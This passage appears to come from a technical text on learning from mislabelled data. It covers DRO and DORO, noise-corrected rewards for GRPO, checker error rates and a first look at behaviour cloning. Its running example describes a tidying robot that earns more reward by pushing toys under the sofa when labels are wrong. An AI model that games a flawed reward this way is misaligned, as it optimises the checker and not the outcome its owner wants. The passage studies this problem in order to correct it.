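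## Worst-case training can magnify wrong labels

The 2021 experiments on robust example-based control included no deliberately wrong examples, but researchers have tested a related method, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), with deliberately wrong labels. DRO trains a classifier or other model on labelled examples while an imagined adversary decides how much each example counts. Wrong labels harmed DRO more than they harmed ordinary training.

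Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. DRO minimises the average loss under the worst distribution near the observed one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\ D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $P$ is the observed distribution of labeled examples, $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\rho$ is how far the adversary may move.

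### Training on the worst-fitting fraction

In a common version, the adversary may multiply the weight of any example by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the total weight stays the same. It maximizes the average loss by putting all the weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest losses. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each example in the fifth with the highest losses counts five times and the rest don't count. The average loss over that fifth is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a term from finance.

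This protects rare groups, even if nobody has identified them. If high-shelf rooms make up at least a fifth of the data, the adversary could choose a distribution of high-shelf rooms alone, because no example would need more than five times its normal weight. The average loss on those rooms therefore cannot exceed the CVaR. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any set of groups, if $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share. The bound also covers changes in the mix of cases, such as a move to a house where nearly all the toys go on the high shelf.

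But the adversary chooses weights using only the losses, and a wrong label often has a high loss because correctly labelled examples of the same kind contradict it. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and these examples have the highest losses. Ordinary training gives them 10% of the total weight, while training on the worst 20% gives them half. In general, training on the worst fraction $\alpha$ gives a share $\varepsilon$ of such examples $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the weight, up to all of it. Lowering $\alpha$ to protect smaller groups therefore also gives wrong labels more weight.

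The effect can reach the tidying robot's reward. Suppose the owner adds 100 photographs correctly labelled "untidy", 30 of which show toys under the sofa. With the ten wrongly labelled "tidy", the collection now has 40 photographs of such rooms. The classifier detects only a clear floor in each, so it must give all 40 the same output. Suppose it fits the other 160 photographs perfectly. Ordinary training gives the 40 an output of 0.25, because a quarter of them are labelled "tidy". Training on the worst-fitting 10%, or 20 photographs, raises the output to 0.5, because ten of those 20 are wrongly labelled. If the robot's reward is this output, pushing toys under the sofa earns twice as much as it would with ordinary training.

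### Discarding the worst before taking the worst case

Zhai's group looked for this effect in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will commit another crime within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases using ordinary training, CVaR and a smoother worst-case method. Both worst-case methods gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Both methods steadily reduced their training loss, so a failure to minimise it was not the cause.

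The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 cases, both worst-case methods became accurate and stable. This alone does not show that wrong labels had caused the problem, because the procedure also removes people who are unusual but correctly labelled. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random gave stronger evidence. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both worst-case methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

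Their remedy, DORO, discards a share $\varepsilon$ of the data before taking the worst case:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{P'}\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $P'$ is what remains of the data after the removal and $Q$ is any distribution that the worst-case method allows around $P'$. In practice, the algorithm sorts each training batch by loss, drops the examples at the top, and applies the worst-case weights to the rest. A dropped example can return later if the model has come to fit it better. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, DORO would drop the robot's ten wrong photographs, and the classifier's output for toys under the sofa would fall to 0, as it should.

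The researchers also tested DORO on two larger datasets. In CelebA, the task is to sort 162,770 photographs of faces by whether the person has blond hair. In CivilComments, it is to sort 269,038 online comments by whether they are toxic. The table shows each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
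| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The differences on COMPAS were small, and the results on CivilComments varied by several points between runs. On CelebA, CVaR helped the worst group even without DORO, but it reduced average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. DORO made training steadier, though still less steady than ordinary training.

These results depended on validation data that recorded each example's group, which a user may not have. The researchers used it to choose $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and the final model, and none of the selection methods they tried without group labels worked well. On CelebA, the best discard share in one experiment was 0.5%, and larger shares eventually lowered the worst group's accuracy. The best $\alpha$ was about 0.25, although the smallest group made up only 0.8% of the data. Wrong labels may partly explain this for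 plain CVaR. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong and fit worst, they get more than 60% of the weight when $\alpha$ is 0.008, the smallest group's share, but only 2% when it is 0.25.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that the worst group's average loss on clean data is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. But that limit already implies that no group of share $\alpha$ can have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The theorem therefore adds something only when $\varepsilon$ is less than about a ninth of $\alpha$. It adds nothing in the case of 10% wrong labels and a worst fraction of 20%.

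Later work supports discarding the highest losses. You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, studied models that predict a number and are trained by minimising the average of the losses between two quantiles. They proved that a small change in the data distribution is guaranteed to have only a small effect on the estimate if and only if the method leaves out the largest losses. Neither plain CVaR nor ordinary averaging does this. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extended DORO's two steps to models of how long patients survive. The loss in these models compares patients with one another, so an algorithm cannot simply rank them by their individual losses.

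### A guarantee against deliberate corruption

DORO's theorems describe the best possible solution of its objective, but there is no proof that the algorithm finds it. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, gave the first efficient algorithm with a proven error bound for corrupted training data combined with a later shift. In their model, someone inspects a clean sample and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it with anything they like. The learner trains on the result, and then faces a distribution that has shifted away from the clean one. The uncertainty set is therefore centred on the clean distribution $P_0$, which the learner never sees:

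$$\min_w\ \max_{Q:\ W_1(P_0,Q)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(w;x,y)\big].$$

Here $w$ is the list of the model's weights on the features $x$, and $y$ is the label. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the version with a guarantee, the adversary may move the features but not the labels.

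For the losses they study, the inner maximum equals the average loss on clean data plus the penalty $\rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|$, where $\zeta$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $\|w\|$ measures the size of the weights. The problem is then an ordinary minimisation, except that the clean average is unknown. At each step, the algorithm replaces a plain average over the examples with a robust estimate, which limits the influence of a minority of extreme points.

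With enough data, the resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\|w^*\|\,\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $w^*$ is the best set of weights and $\sigma^2$ now limits the variance of the features in any direction. The bound does not grow with the number of features, and cutting the share of corrupted examples to a quarter halves it. It covers systematic and even malicious label errors, because the proof assumes nothing about the labels.

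The guarantee applies to models that score a case by a weighted sum of its features, such as logistic regression, and the loss must be convex with a limited slope. It does not cover a neural network that judges camera images. The algorithm also needs values for $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$. Its adversary moves features instead of changing how much each example counts. Protecting against this kind of shift avoids the conflict between rare groups and wrong labels, but a rare kind of room still counts only in proportion to its share of the data.

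### Counting high-loss examples less

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, notes that the statistician Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that withstand outliers. DRO now deals with a different problem. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the difference by the order of events. DRO prepares for a change that comes after training, about which the data contain no evidence, so it assumes the worst. In robust statistics, the damage happened before training, and the data still contain evidence of what the clean distribution looked like. It then makes sense to search for the most favourable correction:

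$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big].$$

Replacing the maximum with a minimum reverses the weights. When the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance between distributions, DRO gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where $\lambda > 0$ depends on $\rho$, and the optimistic version uses $e^{-\ell/\lambda}$. With logarithmic loss and $\lambda = 1$, DRO gives a label that the model assigns a probability of 0.1 nine times the weight of one it assigns 0.9, while the optimistic version gives it one ninth the weight.

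*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) builds similar behaviour into the loss. When the model assigns a label very low probability, the new losses stop pulling the model towards that label or push it away. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues keep DRO's emphasis on high losses but clip the weights. They argue that discarding examples, as DORO does, wastes data when nobody is corrupting it on purpose.

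The optimistic weighting sacrifices the rare cases that DRO protects. In a simple example from Blanchet and colleagues, a statistician estimates the centre of a set of numbers by choosing the estimate and the weights together. With one natural limit on the weights, the result is the median, which barely changes when a minority of the numbers lie far from the rest, whether those numbers are errors or real but rare cases.

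### The same loss from a rare success and a wrong label

Like clipping, these methods cannot distinguish the sofa from the acceptable cupboard. If the ten disputed photographs had been taken with the toys in the cupboard and its door closed, they would still show only a clear floor, so every loss and every output would be the same. The correct output is 0 for the sofa, which DORO gives, and 0.25 for the cupboard, so no rule that uses only the losses can be correct in both cases.

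Discarding rare examples can reduce accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that when data contain many rare kinds of case, a model may have to memorise single, seemingly useless examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) adds that a learner cannot identify which rare examples it could safely ignore. Networks seem to store the rare examples they need and those they could ignore in the same way. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which removing the neurons associated with memorising stopped a network from reproducing noisy labels but also made it do worse on new data.

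A network's predictions over the course of training can help distinguish wrongly labelled examples from hard, correctly labelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a harmless mole labelled as melanoma with a correctly labelled mole that is hard to recognise. The network's uncertainty alone did not reliably separate such cases. But its predictions mostly differed from wrong labels throughout training, while for hard, correctly labelled images they matched the label at some times and not at others.

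### Information that can separate them

Weighting groups instead of individual examples helps when wrong labels are a minority in every group. Group DRO does this, raising the weight of groups with high losses. If 10% of the labels in every group are wrong, wrong labels keep 10% of the total weight however the groups are weighted. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for this approach under arbitrary label noise, but only for a single artificial neuron. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the method needs a group label for every training and validation example. Group DRO can also magnify errors if wrong labels make up a whole group. If the ten sofa photographs formed one group, it would increase their weight until the classifier fitted their wrong labels.

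If at most 2% of the labels are wrong, a kind of room that makes up 5% of the examples cannot consist entirely of errors, even if the model fits it badly. The bound doesn't rule this out for kinds that make up less than 2%, and DORO may discard those completely.

A small sample with checked labels can show which high losses come from wrong labels. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* tested programs that flag labels that a model rates as unlikely. One test had 90 points of one class and 10 of another, with five wrong labels in each, and the ten points ranked most suspicious were the whole minority class. In a set of text messages, the five most suspicious were all labelled as spam, and three of them were spam. Adjusting the model's confidence to match how often it was right on separate examples led the programs to flag points from both classes and, in the text messages,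 to find spam that had been labelled as legitimate. A few dozen separate examples were enough to help, and correctly labelled ones worked best.

Even so, a random sample may contain none of the rare cases that matter. A random sample of 20 photographs has an 88% chance of including a kind of room that makes up 10% of the collection, but only an 18% chance of including one that makes up 1%. The robot's owner would learn more by rechecking the photographs with the highest losses, because looking behind the sofa or in the cupboard shows whether a label is wrong, which the loss alone cannot show.

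## Correcting for random label errors with known or estimated rates

When label errors are random, knowing two error rates is enough to correct for them on average, without rechecking the photographs to find the mislabelled ones. An agent can often learn the right behaviour without knowing the rates.

### What constant error rates do to a reward

Let $y$ be 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, and let $\tilde y$ be the label that the agent sees. Write $\eta_+$ for the false-positive rate and $\eta_-$ for the false-negative rate. A failure gets the label 1 with probability $\eta_+$, and a success gets it with probability $1-\eta_-$. One formula covers both cases:

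$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y \mid y] = \eta_+ + J\,y, \qquad J = 1-\eta_+-\eta_-.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often.

If a policy succeeds in a fraction $v$ of attempts, its average label is $\eta_+ + Jv$. When $J$ is positive, the policy that succeeds most often still has the highest average label. When $J$ is zero, all policies have the same average label, and when $J$ is negative, the policy that fails most often has the highest.

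Suppose the tidying robot's owner now looks in at random moments and marks the room pass or fail, passing 10% of untidy rooms and failing 20% of tidy ones. The low-shelf policy, which keeps the room tidy 80% of the time, gets an average label of 0.66. The high-shelf policy gets 0.38 and the sofa policy 0.10, so the average labels rank the policies correctly. If the owner instead passed 60% of untidy rooms and failed 50% of tidy ones, $J$ would be $-0.1$. The averages would then be 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60, so the robot would push the toys under the sofa.

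The argument holds only if every policy collects the same number of labels. If an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, and the owner labels every moment until then, a robot that takes longer collects more false positives.

In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed the simplest case, where every label has the same chance $\eta$, below one half, of being flipped. They showed that a learner can still learn by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, but their bound on the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. This is $1/J^2$, since $J = 1-2\eta$ when the two error rates are equal. Flipping 40% of the labels therefore multiplies the bound by 25. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan and colleagues let the two rates differ and showed how to change a loss so that its average over noisy labels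 equals the original loss's average over clean ones.

### The backward correction

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, applied this idea to rewards. Solving the identity for $y$ suggests replacing each label with

$$\hat y = \frac{\tilde y - \eta_+}{J}.$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, $J$ is 0.7, so an observed 1 becomes $0.9/0.7 = 1.286$ and an observed 0 becomes $-0.1/0.7 = -0.143$. A true success gets the first value 80% of the time and the second 20%, for an average of $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$. A failure averages $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$. The corrected label is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true label, although it is never exactly 0 or 1.

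The price is variance, which is $\eta_-(1-\eta_-)/J^2$ for a true success and $\eta_+(1-\eta_+)/J^2$ for a failure.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | An observed 1 becomes | An observed 0 becomes | Variance, true success | Variance, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.286 | −0.143 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.333 | −1.000 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.000 | −4.000 | 25 | 24 |

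For a success classifier, the same correction applies to the loss. With $L_1$ and $L_0$ as before, an example labelled 1 contributes $\big((1-\eta_+)L_1 - \eta_- L_0\big)/J$, and one labelled 0 contributes $\big((1-\eta_-)L_0 - \eta_+ L_1\big)/J$. With no false positives and a labelling propensity of $e = 1-\eta_-$, this correction reduces to the weights $1/e$ and $1-1/e$ used for missing labels. The corrected loss can be negative, so a neural network can drive it below zero by memorising its examples.

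Whether the correction changes what an agent learns depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice for language models, samples a group of responses to the same problem and scores each by its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes $\eta_+$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1/J$, so GRPO computes the same advantages from corrected and uncorrected labels. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true labels would have. They compute it from the variance of the corrected labels, after subtracting the part that random flips add.

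They also used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. With one pair of rates for all problems, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This doesn't change the direction in which the reward moves the policy, but it matters when training also includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the initial policy. The best policy then weights each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the wrong-drawer experiments. Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between a success and a failure from 1 to $J$, so without the correction, training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$.

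Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and $\beta = 0.2$. Training on clean labels would raise its success rate to 97%. With $J = 0.4$, the best policy reaches only 65%, however long training lasts. Either dividing the labels by $J$ or multiplying $\beta$ by 0.4 would restore the 97%.

### The forward correction and losses that need no rates

When $J$ is small, dividing by it produces large, erratic rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived a forward correction that avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. An accepted response gets the weight $\eta_-$ and a rejected one gets $-(1-\eta_-)$. With a false-negative rate of 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight for a true success is then $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. For a failure it is $-J$ at any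 false-positive rate, so successes average $J more than failures.

These weights equal the observed label minus 0.8. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected update, so with constant error rates the forward correction moves the policy in the same average direction as the raw labels. Any gain must come from smaller random variation or from how the weights combine with the rest of the algorithm. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections outperformed uncorrected training in mathematics, and that the forward correction converged faster and was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true rates, on wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes, where the chance of an error depends on the question.

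A success classifier has its own forward correction, which adjusts the prediction rather than the labels. Training compares $\eta_+ + JC$ with the observed labels, where $C$ is the classifier's output, so the best $C$ is the true success probability. This version requires both error rates.

Some losses need neither rate. A loss is *symmetric* if $L_1 + L_0$ is the same constant for every output. Absolute error has this property, because it charges $1-C$ for a success and $C$ for a failure, which always add up to 1. If every label flips with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is

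$$(1-\eta)L + \eta(1-L) = (1-2\eta)L + \eta,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the true label. Below 50% noise, the same classifier minimises both the noisy and the clean loss. Logarithmic loss is not symmetric, since $L_1 + L_0$ grows without limit as the output approaches 0 or 1.

Training with absolute error requires stricter conditions than $J > 0$. With unequal rates, absolute error multiplies the loss on successes by $1-2\eta_-$ and the loss on failures by $1-2\eta_+$. If both rates are below one half and a perfect classifier exists, that classifier still has the lowest loss. With a false-negative rate of 0.7 and no false positives, $J$ is 0.3, but the factor for successes is $-0.4$, so training teaches the classifier to reject successes. Absolute error also pushes every output towards 0 or 1. A closed toy chest that holds the toys 60% of the time would get an output of 1, so the robot could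 not tell a likely success from a certain one.

### Estimating the rates

Estimating the error rates requires finding out whether some of the outcomes were truly successes. The share of outcomes that pass is not enough, because it equals $\eta_+ + Jv$. Even if the true share of successes $v$ (the class prior) is known, this gives one equation for two unknown rates.

The simplest way to estimate the error rates is an audit, in which a person carefully judges a random sample of the agent's outcomes. The false-positive rate is the share of audited failures that the checker passed, and the false-negative rate is the share of audited successes that it rejected. If successes are rare, the estimate of the false-negative rate is imprecise. For example, if an audit of 500 outcomes contains 20 successes, an estimated false-negative rate of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.09.

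El Mansouri and colleagues avoided this shortage by building a balanced calibration set. They set aside a fifth of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers, and changed numbers in half of the correct solutions to create failures. That gave them 747 examples of each kind on which to test a reward model. They also proved how many examples guarantee a given precision. To estimate $J$ within a relative error $\delta$, with 95% confidence, it is enough to have

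$$\frac{2\ln 80}{\delta^2 J^2}$$

examples of each kind. For a reward model with a $J$ of 0.46, their 747 examples guarantee an error below 23.5%. The guarantee is cautious, since the usual standard-error formula gives about 10%. A larger worry is that a correct solution with a changed number may be easier to reject than the mistakes a language model makes on its own. The estimated false-positive rate would then be too low.

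In Dr. GRPO, an error in estimating $J$ only changes the size of the updates, as long as the estimate has the right sign. When the true $J$ is close to zero, sampling error can make the estimate negative, and the correction then trains the agent to fail.

A second checker can replace some of the human work. Cai and colleagues send some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small language model. Suppose the rules accept 400 answers and reject 600, and the second checker examines 60 of the rejected answers and finds that six, or 10%, are correct. This suggests that about 60 of the 600 rejected answers are correct. If the 400 accepted answers are also correct, there are 460 correct answers, and the false-negative rate is $60/460$, or 13%. The estimate can be updated as the agent changes, but it depends on the second checker being right and on the rules almost never accepting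 a wrong answer.

*TinyV* (2025) repairs the labels themselves, using a small model to check the answers that the rules reject and overturn the rejections it classifies as mistaken. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points, with 6% more time per training step. Every mistaken reversal turns a correct rejection into a false positive, and they note that the false-positive rate of this second check is unreported.

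### How often checkers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected the rates in the first four rows of the table, and the last three rows are from El Mansouri and colleagues. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and APPS is a set of programming tasks. A rubric judge is a language model that marks a response against a list of criteria.

| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ |
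|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B reward model, APPS | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

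Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the answer key.

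Unit tests run a program on only a few inputs, so they mostly err by accepting wrong programs. For MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of one model's programs that a longer list of tests rejected. That figure overstates the false positives, since only about half of the disputed programs turned out to be wrong. Tests that language models wrote for code repairs erred in the opposite direction, and 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

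Language-model judges usually err towards accepting, with exceptions such as AceMath. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a set of rules or a model.

Researchers usually score robot success detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector judges correctly. $J$ is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, so its $J$ was 0.54. On assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts touch, no detector exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60, so $J$ was at most 0.20. When the evidence was ambiguous, the detectors tended to predict success.

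*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a detector that scored 95.2% on new attempts by a familiar type of robot but 78.2% on attempts from laboratories missing from its robot training data, with $J$ falling from 0.90 to 0.56. In the new laboratories, the detector often underestimated the probability of success, the opposite of the FailBench pattern. A user who measures both error rates in one laboratory and uses them to correct labels in another may therefore correct in the wrong proportions.

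### Training language models on wrong rewards

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends. They modelled GRPO as a competition between ways of solving a problem. In the simplest version, with one right way and one wrong way, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -c\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

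where $c$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed labels. The sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, as they would with clean labels.

They estimate that halving $J$ doubles the number of steps, but the slowdown is worse late in training. With clean labels, $\sigma$ shrinks as the model approaches perfection, and dividing by it enlarges the updates. False negatives keep $\sigma$ from shrinking, so wrong answers decline in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$. Cutting them to a tenth then multiplies the total training time by ten, compared with about three with clean labels.

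To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the test verdicts independently and used no penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first try after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
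|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the theory. At the same $J$, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the formula explains why. On a problem the model solves 13% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 when all errors are false negatives and 0.7 when all are false positives. The claim about the final result remains untested because the runs with errors were still behind when training stopped.

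In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others. In their main experiment, they flipped the verdicts on all 16 responses to a problem together. The score is the average share of unit tests passed, minus a small penalty for responses without a code block. With clean rewards, the score was 0.890 late in training.

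| Share of groups flipped | Change in score, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

Flipping every verdict in a group is a mild error. It exactly reverses each advantage in the group, so with a flip rate of $p$ the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one. Independent flips distort the comparison between responses within the group. If one of 16 responses is correct and each verdict flips with probability 0.1, an average of 1.5 wrong responses pass, against 0.9 correct ones. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 10% of individual responses, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they flipped whole groups.

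They also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges. The best score was 0.871 when training with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct test outcomes, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it accepted an outcome. They did only one training run per judge, and the judges' errors may not be random.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped rewards independently and trained five small models with Dr. GRPO. The table shows their percentage accuracy with clean rewards, then at two pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates, before and after the backward correction.

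| Model and task | Clean | 0.1 and 0.2, uncorrected | Corrected | 0.3 and 0.4, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

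The correction helped in every case but usually recovered only part of the loss. With real reward models and estimated rates, it added between 2.3 and 6.7 points on GSM8K. On programming tasks, it added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. In one experiment with ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the labels without changing the division, which by their argument should make no difference. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If equivalent runs can differ by nearly four points, a gain of two or three is weak evidence. Chance may also help explain why the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat its own clean baseline by five points, although they suggest that the correction acts as regularisation.

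Gupta and Joshi report that the method of Cai and colleagues scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when the added false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Without correction, errors in the mathematics reward also damaged unrelated abilities, and Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

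### Why the studies disagree about harmless noise

Plesner and colleagues reported a loss of 0.6 points at a $J$ of 0.6, while El Mansouri and colleagues reported a loss of almost 13 points with Qwen3-4B at a $J$ of 0.7. Part of this difference comes from how the errors were grouped, since one team flipped whole sets of responses and the other flipped responses one at a time. Lv (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also grouped the flips, reversing every reward for a given question. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B then reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

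The effect of label errors also depends on the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so errors could slow training without lowering the accuracy it would eventually reach. El Mansouri and colleagues kept the penalty, and their analysis, like that of Rad and colleagues, shows that random errors then lower the final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping improved the result of training without label correction by about six points in a short test.

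Plesner and colleagues also never corrupted the penalty for a missing code block. Even with half of the groups flipped, the model could still learn to put its answer in a code block, and part of its improvement may have come from that.

More computing power does not necessarily make up for random label errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports experiments on GSM8K with two Qwen2.5 models, in which random errors continued to reduce performance as the number of responses per problem rose. These experiments only partly test the theory by Rad and colleagues, which concerns the limit of very long training.

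The choice of model may matter as much as any of these settings. In Lv's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which have a $J$ of zero. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse.

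One possible explanation is that the Qwen model's original training data included the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

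## Imitating demonstrations when some of them are bad

A demonstration has no pass-or-fail label, so an agent has no label error rates to correct for. Whoever supplies it presents every action in it as worth copying, and a bad demonstration therefore amounts to a series of false positives.

### Cloning copies the mixture

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as prediction. It usually minimises the average *log loss* over the $N$ recorded pairs of state and action:

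$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_\pi\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Maximum-likelihood behavioral cloning selects the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. If the policy is flexible enough, it chooses each action as often as the demonstrators did in that state.

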